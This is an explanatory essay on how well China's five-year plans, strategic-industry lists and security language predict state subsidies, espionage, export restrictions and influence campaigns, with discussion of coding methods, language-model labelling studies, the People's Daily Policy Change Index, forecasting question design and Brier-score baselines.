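# Forecasting what governments will do about AI from their plans, strategic-sector lists and security language

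## What official plans say, and what it would mean for them to predict

Governments publish a good deal about what they want from their economies. China's leaders adopt a plan every five years, and American, European and Japanese officials keep lists of the minerals, products and technologies they regard as critical. Outsiders read these texts to predict which industries a government will subsidise, whose secrets its agents will try to steal, which exports it will restrict and where it will try to sway foreign opinion. Judging how well the texts predict these actions requires comparing past texts with what governments did afterwards.

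On 12 March 2026 China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. Nineteen days later *Wondering where China's cyber effort will go next?* (2026), a commentary in The Strategist, on the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, advised companies and governments to use the plan as a guide to Chinese hacking. It argues that state-backed hackers will probably concentrate on semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, industrial software and the infrastructure behind AI, because the plan gives these fields priority and foreign export controls hold China back in them. As evidence it cites the 13th plan (2016–2020), which gave priority to 5G mobile networks and was followed by Chinese intrusions into telecoms companies.

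The idea is at least one planning cycle older than that. In CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets*, Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike called the previous plan "effectively a road-map of everything China was going to target". To check a claim that strong, one would need to know how many priority sectors the hackers left alone, and how many sectors they broke into that no planner had mentioned. The Strategist's commentator offers neither number.

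### How China makes a five-year plan

A planning document is an official text that sets goals for the economy, or for one technology, over several years. China has issued them since 1953, when the Communist Party borrowed the Soviet model of detailed, quantitative planning for heavy industry. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, describes how planning has loosened since the reforms of 1979. By the 2000s the plans had become frameworks of priorities with some specific projects, and in 2006 the planners changed the word for "plan" in the title from *jihua* to *guihua*, which has a broader sense of strategic guidance.

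The Party decides the plan's content and the state adopts it. For the 15th plan, the Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 members, set out economic priorities in July 2024. A working group under Xi Jinping then held consultations from January to October 2025 and, by the official account, condensed more than a million comments into about 1,500 suggestions. In October 2025 the Central Committee issued formal recommendations, and the government wrote the plan from them. The legislature approved it by 2,758 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions (NPC Observer, 2026). Harris finds that the final text adds detail to the October recommendations without leaving their main topics. Most of the news in the plan was therefore available to forecasters five months before the March vote.

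On the day of the vote, the legislature also passed a law on how to make and carry out such plans. The law turns established practice into statute, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) presents the adopted text alongside its three earlier drafts. Three provisions matter most to a forecaster. Article 24 requires national plans for particular sectors and regions to be based on the five-year plan. Article 27 directs central government money first to the plan's major strategic tasks, policy measures and engineering projects. Article 34 makes progress on the plan a measure of how well regions and ministries perform. The law took effect only in March 2026, so the whole record for testing the plans predates it.

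The plan binds officials less tightly than its reputation suggests, at least on technology. Eight of its twenty numerical targets are binding. In EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, these cover schooling, carbon emissions, non-fossil energy, air, water, forests, and grain and energy capacity. The targets for research spending, patents and the digital economy are "anticipatory", meaning that officials expect to meet them but are not held accountable for each one. For industrial goals, the drafters promise a favourable policy and legal environment. The plan therefore gives someone forecasting state action on chips or batteries a list of names and a general direction, but no quotas.

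### The sectors on the lists

A designation is the official naming of a sector or technology as strategic, critical or a priority. The longest-lived Chinese list dates from September 2010, when the State Council, China's cabinet, picked seven "strategic emerging industries". Branstetter and Li's *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy* traces it to the catalogues the government has kept since 1989, which sort industries into those it supports, those it restricts and those it wants to eliminate.

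The seven industries then got their own sector plans. The US-China Business Council (USCBC, 2013) summarised the plan for 2011–2015, which the State Council released in July 2012, about eighteen months into the period. The next one, the State Council's *13th National Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016), is dated 29 November 2016, eleven months into its period. It aimed to raise these industries from about 8% of GDP in 2015 to 15% by 2020. It also added digital creative industries and regrouped everything under five "pillars". *China Issues 13th Five Year Plan for Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016), by the law firm King & Spalding, still counted seven industries, though it reported an output target for the digital creative one. Two careful readers of the same plan could therefore easily disagree about how many sectors it designates.

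Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in May 2015, is a separate ten-year manufacturing programme that covers ten sectors. The table pairs these sectors approximately with the seven industries.

| Strategic emerging industries (from 2010) | Nearest Made in China 2025 sectors (2015) |
|---|---|
| Next-generation information technology | Next-generation information technology, including chips |
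| High-end equipment manufacturing | Machine tools and robotics; aviation and space equipment; offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships; advanced rail equipment |
| New energy | Electrical equipment, including solar and wind power |
| New materials | New materials |
| New-energy vehicles | Energy-saving and new-energy vehicles |
| Biology | Biopharma and high-performance medical devices |
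| Energy saving and environmental protection | (no counterpart) |
| (no counterpart) | Agricultural machinery |

The programme's best-known goal was for Chinese producers to supply 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025 (ISDP, *Made in China 2025*). Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a staff report for a US congressional commission, describe the 70% as an aim for the whole economy and think it likely that officials raised some sector targets to fit it. The more than 250 sector targets come from a companion volume by an advisory body, known as the Green Book. China's government calls the book non-binding, but many analysts treat it as semi-official because its targets are so specific and a vice premier publicly endorsed it. Blaugher and colleagues judge that China broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors, but this finding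 is about how industries performed, while a forecaster of state conduct is concerned with what the state did to meet the goals.

All these lists are so broad that an outsider can learn little from an industry's inclusion. Branstetter and Li point out that the industries designated in the 1990s covered nearly all of manufacturing, because every region, faction and ministry argued for a place and got one. They see much the same breadth in the seven industries of 2010. The 15th plan is also broad, with eight named strategic emerging industries, including robotics and aerospace, and a further group of "industries of the future" that ranges from quantum technology and nuclear fusion to AI in robots.

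Other governments have similar lists. The US Geological Survey publishes a list of critical minerals, and the White House has issued lists of critical and emerging technologies. The European Commission named ten critical technology areas in 2023. Japan's government designates "specified critical products" under a 2022 economic security law.

### Security language

Some texts present a sector as a matter of national security, which goes further than calling it important. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, treats security as something people do with words. A speaker, usually an official, presents an issue as an existential threat to something that must survive, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The book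 calls the whole process securitization, and the speaker's part alone, before anyone has accepted it, a securitizing move.

The State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) opens with something close to a textbook securitizing move. It states that "without a strong manufacturing industry, there will be no country and no nation", and ties manufacturing to national security in the next sentence. The audience is harder to identify, because the officials who received the notice could not openly reject its argument. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and its own ministries and told them to implement it meticulously.

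In securitization theory, securitization succeeds only when the audience accepts exceptional measures. Suppose an analyst counts a sector as "securitized" because export bans or emergency funds followed, then reports that securitization predicts export bans. That result proves nothing, because the analyst used the outcome to define the predictor. Forecasters can avoid this by recording only the security language in official texts and treating the measures as the outcome to forecast.

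Security language in China's five-year plans may be becoming less useful for forecasting. *China's Roadmap to Becoming a Science, Technology, and Innovation Great Power* (Cheung, Naughton and Hagt, 2022) found that the 14th plan (2021–2025) put security on a level with economic development, while earlier plans of the reform era gave it a small role. The 15th plan includes "ensuring both development and security" among its core principles. Wording that covers the entire economy does not distinguish one sector from another, so only language attached to a particular sector is of much use.

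### Four kinds of state action

"What the state will do" needs pinning down too. Four kinds of conduct come up most often when people read plans as forecasts.

A subsidy is money, or something worth money, that a government gives firms on terms the market would not offer, including grants, tax breaks, cheap loans from state banks and share purchases by state funds. This definition excludes other tools that Blaugher and colleagues describe China using for the same ends, such as barriers to foreign entrants and forced transfer of technology. Espionage is the secret collection, by a state or people working for it, of information that its owner is trying to protect. An export restriction is a legal rule that bans or caps the sale or transfer of a good or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. An influence campaign is an organised effort by a state to change what people in another country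 believe or do while hiding who is behind it.

Some government actions are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Governments publish most export restrictions because exporters need to know the rules to follow them. Researchers can partly reconstruct subsidies from budgets and company accounts. Espionage and influence campaigns enter the record only when someone detects them and works out who was responsible, which biases the evidence in favour of the plans. If companies follow the Strategist commentator's advice and watch their networks more closely in the sectors that Chinese planners favour, they will find more intruders there, and the plan will look like a better guide to hacking even if the hackers' behaviour has not changed.

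### Intent, cause and forecast

When people say a plan shows what China will do, they may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The intent claim is that the text reveals what the leaders want. The law supports this, since Article 4 defines the plan as, among other things, a statement of the state's strategic intentions. But the leaders choose what to publish. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2022 that the government had not released its science and technology plan for 2021–2035, and that the drafters of the 14th plan avoided the phrases "Made in China 2025" and "military-civil fusion", which had caused a backlash abroad. Military-civil fusion, the push to merge the civilian and defence economies, continued anyway. Harris notes that the 15th plan contains no direct reference to the property collapse of 2021–22, which the leaders are very unlikely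 to have forgotten. So although a plan's contents are decent evidence of what the leaders intend, the absence of a goal is poor evidence that they don't hold it.

The causal claim is that the state acts as it does because of the text. Article 27 is a plausible channel, as the money is supposed to follow the plan. But Branstetter and Li argue that central officials often cannot measure what they want, and that local governments and firms exploit this and frustrate the plans. Sometimes the action also came before the plan. Blaugher and colleagues observe that state support had already put China on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before Made in China 2025 existed. Naughton (2021), in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978-2020*, warns against a similar mistake about the economy as a whole. He dates China's industrial policies from about 2006 and finds that they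 grew large only around 2008–2010, too late to explain China's economic rise, which he credits mainly to the market reforms after 1978.

The forecasting claim is weaker than the causal claim. It holds if reading the plan helps an outsider put better probabilities on state actions. A forecaster needs only this claim, and it can be true when the causal claim is false. If leaders who already fund shipyards also write shipyards into the plan, the plan is a good guide to where the money goes without causing the spending. The causal claim can also be true when the forecasting claim is false. If planners list every industry and every industry gets money as a result, the plan causes the spending but doesn't help a forecaster guess who gets it.

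TaoSecurity's *To Be Hacked or Not To Be Hacked?*, a blog post from September 2012, shows how hard it can be to separate the claims in practice. In it, a security specialist went through an official Chinese statement listing the seven strategic emerging industries, and warned that Chinese intruders had "already" broken into them. If the break-ins came before the list, the list did not cause them, though a company in one of those industries could still have taken it as a sign to expect more. But the State Council had first named the seven in 2010, so some of the break-ins may have come after the list. The post also describes theft from target industries as a pattern of the previous ten to twelve years, which would put its start well before 2010. A company that already knew about those earlier break-ins might have learned nothing more from the list.

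## Choosing the documents and turning them into data

Chinese officials state their aims in many kinds of text, from leaders' speeches to draft regulations, and some kinds are much closer to government action than others. A forecaster has to decide which texts to read and how to record their contents so that two people reading the same text would write down the same thing.

### From speeches to draft rules

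The table ranks seven kinds of text by how close they are to action, starting with the furthest. The delays are only rough guides, because they come from single dated cases or from the terms of the texts.

| Text | What it commits anyone to | Time until action |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech or new slogan | Nothing in law; officials take it as a cue | About 13 months in two cases |
| Plan outline | A direction for five years and a few binding targets | Any time in the five years |
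| Sector plan | A list of favoured industries and an overall goal | The plan itself came out 11 to 18 months into the period |
| Provincial plan | The province's own officials and budget | Within the same five years |
| Implementing rule | A named agency, and often the firms it regulates | The rule gives the date |
| Fund or budget line | A sum of money | The budget year, or the life of the fund |
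| Draft regulation | Nobody until the final version, though most of the text is there | 11 months in one case, none in another |

In a chronology in Chan and Zhong's *Reading China* (2018), policy followed two Chinese slogans after 13 months each. The Communist Party endorsed "socialist market economy" in October 1992 and began the matching broad reforms in November 1993. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, first used "socialist harmonious society" in September 2004, and the matching social policies followed in October 2005. Both cases make slogans look like more reliable predictors of policy than they are, because historians tend to leave out slogans that no policy followed.

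Drafts can give long notice of a law. Wei's comparison of the versions of the 2026 planning law starts with a draft from April 2025, eleven months before the law took effect. But on 16 October 2026 the government opened a consultation on its catalogue of technologies that firms may not export freely, and in the same document announced interim registration requirements for related exports. Anyone who waited for the final catalogue would have missed these requirements, which came first. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of official texts, lists the consultation and the requirements under a single entry.

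The text closest to government action varies with the type of action. For an export restriction it is the draft rule or an official warning to another government, and for a subsidy it is the budget line. Espionage and influence campaigns have no equivalent because governments don't publish rules for carrying them out, so forecasters of those actions have only the upper rows of the table to work with. Texts closer to action also give less warning, so a forecast for two years ahead has to rest mostly on plans, even when better evidence will appear later.

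### How far provinces copy the centre

Each Chinese province writes its own plan, but these plans provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the central government shapes much of what goes into them. In *The determinants and effectiveness of industrial policy in china*, Wu, Zhu and Groenewold (2019) compared national and provincial plans industry by industry, from the 9th plan to the 12th (1996–2015), and found that the central government's preferences were a key determinant of the provincial plans.

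Provinces seem to have moved closer to the centre towards the end of that period. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to extract target industries, tone and policy tools from three million central, provincial and municipal documents issued between 2000 and 2022. They identify 2013, the year after Xi Jinping took over the Party, as a turning point, when central policies became broader and stronger and local governments complied more. In slides for ABFER, an association of economists in Asia, a discussant cautions that the legal database behind the study covers central documents comprehensively but may not cover local ones as well. If the missing texts are mostly local experiments, the study overstates compliance. Still, the finding is consistent with the planning law, which the consultancy China Policy describes in its briefing *National Development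 Planning Law* as the latest step in taking discretion back from local governments and ministries.

A forecaster who finds robotics in the national plan and then in twenty provincial plans has not found twenty more pieces of evidence. An outsider learns more from a provincial plan when it departs from the national one or puts local money behind part of it. Wu and colleagues found that favoured industries produced more while a plan was in force, but found no evidence of a benefit after it ended. That is a reason to count a designation only while its plan is in force, unless the next plan renews it.

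### Clear orders and vague ones

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that China's leaders mix vague orders with clear ones on purpose. Foreign scholars had long described Beijing's instructions as vague slogans that local officials interpret as they see fit. Ang calls directives black if they state clearly what officials can do, red if they state clearly what officials cannot do, and grey if they are ambiguous about both, which tacitly leaves officials room to experiment.

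In 1979 China's State Council issued grey guidelines on rural collective enterprises, which neither endorsed nor banned them and told local governments to proceed according to local conditions. The enterprises did well, and in 1984 a black directive plainly told officials to help improve them. Someone who had read the 1979 text as a firm commitment would have expected national backing five years too early.

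Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea on a large scale in *CAPC-CG*, the central government edition of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication corpus. It contains 337,038 laws, regulations and ministerial rules from 1949 to 2023, which the team, including Ang, split into about 3.3 million paragraphs. They added two colours to the original three: yellow for orders that press officials to meet a target or deadline, and charcoal for orders that openly tell officials to be flexible, for example by running local trials.

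Three trained annotators labelled about 6,000 paragraphs by hand. Over three rounds of practice, their agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The team then trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, on the labels and used it to label the rest. On test paragraphs containing instructions for officials, the model chose the right colour 87.5% of the time. Most of its mistakes came from confusing flexible and ambiguous wording, which people also find hard to tell apart.

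The colours are of limited use for technology. Sun and colleagues found that charcoal accounts for about 91% of the signals in science and technology innovation, and the same share in digital transformation. If nearly every technology text has the same colour, colour cannot help a forecaster judge whether chips or robots will get the larger subsidy. A yellow paragraph with a deadline might be worth more attention in a field where officials usually write in charcoal.

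Under the codebook, annotators count a paragraph as a directive only if it gives state bodies something to do, and they label it neutral if it addresses only companies or individuals. An export ban addressed directly to exporters could therefore be labeled neutral.

### Whether language models can spot a change of policy

Judging how policy has changed between two documents is harder than labelling one paragraph. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, built a test of this from 1,000 pairs of Chinese directives, one earlier and one later. The reader first decides whether both govern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one. Different wording can hide the connection between two directives. China imposed its zero-COVID rules in 2020 as epidemic control and lifted them in late 2022 in the language of economic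 growth and social stability, so a search by topic might never connect the two documents.

Experts found the task hard too. Two of them, working separately on 119 pairs, reached an agreement of 0.53. In the 20 cases where both thought a policy had continued, broadened or narrowed, they picked the same one of the three only 7 times. Without special training, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did worse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.28 against the expert labels. Stronger models have since replaced all four and may well do better. The four models' answers were also easy to steer. When they were told in the prompt that about 90% of pairs shared a topic, they labeled at least 95% of pairs as related, compared with 73% for the experts.

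Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), scored 0.52 after training on the expert labels, about level with the two experts. But the annotators had made most of those labels under a loose rule about what counts as the same policy, which the team later tightened. When one coder relabelled 117 pairs, many of them borderline, under the stricter rule, the trained model scored only 0.11 on them, below GPT-5's 0.26. The model had probably learned the first annotators' habits along with the task.

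Reversals were the easiest change to find, because the later document usually cites the earlier one and explicitly repeals it. A forecaster can reasonably leave the search for repeals to a model, but a person should check any claim that a policy has broadened or narrowed.

Chang and colleagues also ran their trained model on pairs of AI-related documents from 1980 to 2024. For the Xi era, it found 1,147 cases of broadening, 86 of narrowing and 18 reversals. Changes of these three kinds made up 9.7% of the pairs in which the later document was national and 1.6% of those in which it was provincial. The exact counts are not very reliable because of the model's weaknesses, but the gap between national and provincial documents is wide and fits other evidence that provinces mostly follow the central government.

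### The Policy Change Index

Julian Chan, of the consultancy Bates White, and Weifeng Zhong, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, used the People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper, instead of directives. Senior leaders approve its most important editorials. Chan and Zhong reason that the Party prepares the public for a new policy before introducing it, so changes in what the editors put on the front page should come before changes in policy. Their data consist of 1,910,989 articles published from the paper's founding in May 1946 to March 2019, about 12% of them on the front page.

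They calculate the index for each quarter in five steps:

1. Take the articles from the previous five years. For the first quarter of 2004, these are the articles from 1999 to 2003.
2. Train a neural network on 80% of them to guess, from the text and details such as length, whether an article ran on the front page.
3. Measure how well the network does on the remaining 20%.
4. Measure how well it does on the new quarter's articles.
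5. Take the difference between the two scores, ignoring the sign.

The score is a standard measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the network's front-page guesses that were right) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Simple accuracy would not work here because a network that never guessed "front page" would be right about 88% of the time, even though its F1 would be close to zero. If the network scored 0.80 on the old articles and 0.65 on the new ones, the index for that quarter would be 0.15. An index near zero means the editors are still choosing front-page stories much as they did before.

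A drop in the score suggests that the editors have adopted priorities the network has not seen, as in early 2004. A rise also counts as a sign of change. In early 1993 the network did better on the new articles than on the old ones. Chan and Zhong read this as a sign that reformers had prevailed, after years when the paper carried both sides of the Party's argument over markets.

### How well the index predicts

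Chan and Zhong tested the index against major events that they compiled from eight well-known works on China's economy and politics. Twelve of the events fall within the period that the index covers, which starts in 1951, and the index anticipated at most six of them. In their account, it jumped months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the reforms of 1978, the speed-up of reform in 1993 and its slowdown in 2005. A spike in early 2013 came before two conflicting moves by Xi, his campaign to revive Maoist ideology and his call that November for market reform. The index gave no advance sign of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the stimulus package of 2008, and it did not register the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Chan and Zhong discuss no spike before the other three events, which are the first five-year plan in 1953, the change of leader after Mao's death in 1976 and the "supply-side"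 reforms of 2015.

They explain each miss. Mao planned the Cultural Revolution in secret, the stimulus was a response to a foreign financial crisis, and the Party did not want to discuss 1989. These explanations are reasonable, but together they imply that the method would miss much of what a forecaster of state action wants to know. Governments hide espionage and influence campaigns, and they may restrict exports in response to another country's move.

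Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms, but it is hard to say what would have counted as one, because they don't define how large a rise must be to count as a spike or how soon a policy change must follow. They also accept that editorial habits, such as printing weather forecasts or Mao quotations on the front page, can move the index.

The index also benefited from hindsight. The network represents words using a model that other researchers had trained on the newspaper's text from 1946 to 2017, so even its results for the 1950s drew on later decades, as Chan and Zhong acknowledge. The lead times are also uncertain. *Reading China* examines a spike in the first quarter of 2004, seven quarters before the policy change of October 2005, while Chan and Zhong, in *The “Value” of Propaganda*, put the lead at five quarters. They have published their code and warn that results will change as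 the models improve, but they cannot release the newspaper data, so outsiders would find the test hard to repeat. In 1993, simply reading Party announcements would have been quicker than using the index, since the Party had endorsed the "socialist market economy" in October 1992, the quarter before the index moved.

A more basic problem for forecasting by sector is that the index is a single number that doesn't identify a subject. To find out what the 1993 spike was about, Chan and Zhong sampled 75 articles that the network had misclassified and 75 that it had classified correctly, then sorted them into topics using their own judgement. Topics such as reform of state-owned firms and support for private ones can't be used to tell whether batteries were about to gain priority relative to chips.

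Counting words in the People's Daily did not work in a narrower test either. In *Predicting Chinese Banking Policy Incidence*, Hsu and Fan (2021) tried to predict how many policies China's banking and insurance regulator would issue each month between 2005 and 2017. The newspaper's mentions of economic reform or financial risk did not help, and neither did interest rates or inflation. The number of policies from the foreign-exchange regulator and the number of State Council policies on construction did help. Hsu and Fan call the work exploratory, and they did not test Chan and Zhong's index. Still, their result suggests that a forecaster of rules should look first at what other official bodies are issuing.

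### The Hong Kong version

During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, Chan and Zhong adapted their method to the narrower question of whether Beijing would crack down as it had in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. They trained a model on the People's Daily's 1989 coverage of the Tiananmen protests to predict the date of each article, then applied it to the newspaper's 2019 articles about Hong Kong. The model's output was always a date in 1989. The closer that date was to 4 June, the more the 2019 coverage resembled the newspaper's language just before the crackdown, when it had begun to call the protesters rioters.

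*Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* (Chan and Zhong, 2021) gives readings up to 7 January 2020. On 5 August 2019 the reading was 26 May 1989, nine days before the Tiananmen crackdown. By 14 October, after China and the United States had agreed on a partial trade deal, it had fallen back to 8 May. Three days later, after the US House of Representatives had passed a bill on human rights in Hong Kong, it was 16 May, and it rose again with the violence of November. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in June 2020 rather than carrying out a Tiananmen-style crackdown.

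The model could output only dates from the run-up to 4 June, so it matched every article to some point before a crackdown. Chan and Zhong name two assumptions behind this method, that there is a clear precedent and that the government is following it. The second seems to have been wrong. They never turned the readings into a probability, so we can't score how wrong the August reading was.

### A coding sheet

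To test designations sector by sector, a forecaster has to code the documents directly. Seven fields are enough to start with, and the table shows them for Made in China 2025.

| Field | Entry | Rule for the coder |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | State Council | Give the body that issued this text. The Green Book of sector targets gets its own sheet |
| Date | May 2015 | Use the date when outsiders could first read the text |
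| Sector | Ten, from information technology to agricultural machinery | Enter each sector on its own line |
| Strength of wording | Clear order to implement; the opening ties manufacturing as a whole to national security | Copy out the words, and note whether they concern one sector or all |
| Quantity promised | Chinese producers to supply 40%, then 70%, of core components and materials | Enter only numbers that appear in this text |
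| Deadline | 2020 for the 40%, 2025 for the 70% | Leave blank if the text gives none |
| Body responsible | Provincial governments and the State Council's ministries | Name one lead body if the text does |

Two people should fill in the sheet separately, before either looks up what the government later did. They will disagree most about the wording field, and they should keep both answers when they cannot settle on one.

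The 40% and 70% goals do not commit any official to a grant, a loan or an export rule, so someone forecasting subsidies needs a second sheet for a later document that names a fund and an amount.

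## Setting the question and the baseline

A completed coding sheet records what officials promised. To learn whether a promise predicted anything, a forecaster has to define in advance what would count as fulfilling it, then find out how often the same outcome occurs in industries that planners didn't name.

### From a prediction to a question

The forecast "China will prioritise AI" cannot be proved wrong, because a speech, a budget line or a new office in a ministry would each confirm it. Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events and are scored on them, gives contributors a test for such sentences in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, and credits the test to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The question writer imagines asking the question of a clairvoyant who can see the whole future. If the clairvoyant couldn't answer yes or no, the question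 needs rewriting.

To pass, a question needs an actor, an action, a threshold, a date and a source that settles it. The table shows one way to turn the sentence about AI into a question, using a made-up example about subsidies.

| Part | Entry | What it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | China's Ministry of Finance, directly or through a fund in which it is the largest shareholder | City funds and state banks |
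| Action | Buys shares in a company that earns most of its revenue from AI software or services | Speeches, loans, tax breaks |
| Threshold | At least 1 billion yuan in one company | Token stakes |
| Date | 1 January to 31 December 2028, Beijing time | "In the coming years" |
| Source | A filing by the company or a notice from the fund; failing both, reports by two international news agencies; if none appears by 31 March 2029, the answer is no | Rumours and later rereadings |

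The resulting question is much narrower than the original sentence. If Beijing gave AI firms cheap electricity but bought no shares in them, the answer would be no, though most people would say that China had prioritised AI. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) calls a question misaligned when it is clear but misses what the person asking cares about. It recommends asking several precise questions on the same theme, and Metaculus gives similar advice.

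A question's source is the part most likely to fail. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025, and a human forecaster later checked 100 of them. Three had no valid answer because the named source had no data. A US government shutdown had stopped one set of figures, and in the other two cases the source had never published what the question needed. Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions.

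Chinese planning documents also contain targets that outsiders cannot check. In 2010 the State Council set a target for seven strategic emerging industries to reach 8% of GDP by 2015. Holz (2020), in *PRC Industrial Policies Postdate Rather than Lead Economic Activity*, points out that these industries cut across the sectors in which China's statistics office reports its figures. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the industries' combined share of GDP, and only a government announcement could settle whether the target was met.

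### Why a list of hits proves little

Even with good questions, a forecaster who finds that the state acted in most of the sectors on a list has weaker evidence of the list's predictive value than it seems, partly because the lists are so long. The statistics office linked the seven industries to 359 of its own sector categories, 236 of them industrial. Holz's sample has 563 industrial sectors, so the designation covers roughly four in ten. The favoured sectors also tend to be those where demand is growing and foreign firms hold valuable trade secrets, so they would attract money and espionage even without a plan.

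The forecaster needs the rate of action in the sectors left off the list. In an invented example, a country has 40 industries and its planners designate 10 as strategic. Over the next five years, the state takes a certain action in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 30.

| | Action | No action | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated | 8 | 2 | 10 | 80% |
| Not designated | 18 | 12 | 30 | 60% |
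| All industries | 26 | 14 | 40 | 65% |

The lift, the rate in designated industries divided by the rate in the others, is 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33. Reporting only the top row, with its eight hits and two false alarms, makes designation sound like a good guide because it omits the rate in the other industries.

The Brier score shows what that lift is worth. For one forecast it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the action happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who ignores the list and gives every industry the base rate of 65% scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 on each of the 26 industries with action and 0.65² = 0.4225 on each of the 14 without:

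(26 × 0.1225 + 14 × 0.4225) / 40 = 9.1 / 40 = 0.2275

A forecaster who uses the list says 80% for designated industries and 60% for the rest:

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 18 × 0.16 + 12 × 0.36) / 40 = 8.8 / 40 = 0.22

Reading the plan improves the score by 0.0075, or about 3%, and even that assumes the forecaster knows both rates in advance and that they hold. For comparison, 29% of the questions written for Bosse and colleagues came out yes, so answering 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. Their best forecasting system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. The questions were different, but the research behind those forecasts improved the score about ten times as much as the designation does here.

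The list can also make forecasts worse. A reader who treats it as a promise, and forecasts 100% for the designated industries and 65% for the others, scores 0.232, which is worse than forecasting without the plan. Each of the two false alarms adds a full point of error before averaging.

The lift could also be due to chance. If two of the eight hits had been misses, the rate among designated industries would have been 60% and there would have been no lift. If the planners had picked their 10 industries at random, they would still have had about a 23% chance of getting eight or more hits.

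When an action is rare, a useful signal may barely change the Brier score. If a state restricts exports in 10% of designated industries and 2% of the others, the lift is 5, and an importer would want to know that. Yet if a quarter of industries are designated, using the designations to forecast lowers the Brier score only from 0.0384 to 0.0372, because almost every forecast is close to zero and almost every outcome is no. A low score on a rare action is therefore not evidence of skill unless it is lower than the score from forecasting the base rate alone.

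When there is no set of industries to count, a forecaster can start from the share of yes-or-no questions that come out yes, which Bosse and colleagues report is about 30% on Metaculus. That is a crude starting point for a question about a new policy, but a useful check on a first guess of 80%.

### Do plans lead or follow?

In the invented example the designation comes first and the action later. Economists disagree about whether Chinese industrial policy works in that order.

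Holz, an economist in Hong Kong, took six sets of policies, from the sector catalogues of the 2000s to the 13th five-year plan, and labelled the industrial sectors that each one favoured or held back. He then used regressions to test whether these labels helped explain investment growth in each sector, controlling for profitability, sales growth, ownership and capital intensity. He did this for 2012–2015 and again for 2015–2017.

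In the earlier period, only two of the six policies had a detectable link to investment. In the sectors named in Made in China 2025, investment grew about 32 percentage points more over the three years than in comparable sectors. In those that the "supply-side" reforms meant to shrink, such as coal and steel, it grew about 53 points less, though this estimate is only marginally significant. But the government launched both policies in 2015, after nearly all of this had happened. Holz quotes Naughton's remark that policymakers "are happy to pick winners after the event". Between 2015 and 2017, investment in the Made in China 2025 sectors grew about 13 points less than elsewhere. With all six policies in the same regression, the shortfall drops to about 9 points and is no longer statistically significant.

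He also doubts that Beijing has the means to steer investment. Private firms made 78% of manufacturing investment in 2015, while state-controlled firms made 7%. State budgets supplied only 6% of all investment funds in 2017.

Holz concedes that officials may have circulated policies internally before publishing them, in which case the investment was following the plan after all. His categories are also coarse. Electric vehicles are not a separate sector in the statistics he used, so a boom in electric cars might not be visible in the figures for all cars. Another limit for forecasting state action is that he measured everyone's investment, not the state's conduct. A sector could receive large subsidies and still show no unusual growth.

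Cen, Fos and Jiang (2020), in *A Race to Lead*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They combined records of about 1.6 million American workplaces with records of 1.1 million Chinese firms, covering 1998 to 2013. For each of China's five-year plans of 2001, 2006 and 2011, they compared the industries the plan encouraged with those it did not, and tested whether the gap between the two groups changed from the five years before the plan to the five years after.

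In the industries that China's plans encouraged, the number of Chinese firms rose by about 15% relative to other industries, while American workplaces and jobs fell by about 5%. Before the plans, encouraged industries and other industries had moved together in both countries. The planners might still have chosen industries that they expected to decline in America, so Cen and colleagues checked share prices and job advertisements, which should reflect what investors and managers expect. Neither weakened in the targeted American industries until a plan was published.

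The same economists revised their estimates in *How Do U.S. Firms Withstand Foreign Industrial Policies?* (2024). American workplaces in a targeted industry lost 5.1% of their jobs, 6.1% of their investment and 3.6% of their output, and their chance of closing rose by one percentage point from the usual 8%. Share prices of Chinese firms in the favoured industries began to climb about a month before the announcement, so some investors in China seem to have known early. A forecaster who dates a plan by its official release will therefore be slightly late.

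*A Race to Lead* counts an industry as targeted only if the plan encouraged it and its subsidies then rose by more than the median. This is a problem for forecasters, because nobody could have known on the day of the plan which subsidies would rise. It matters less to economists, because Cen and colleagues report that their results hold without the subsidy condition. That condition cuts the targeted industries from about 15% of China's GDP to about 9%, which suggests that a good part of what planners encouraged got no unusual increase in subsidies.

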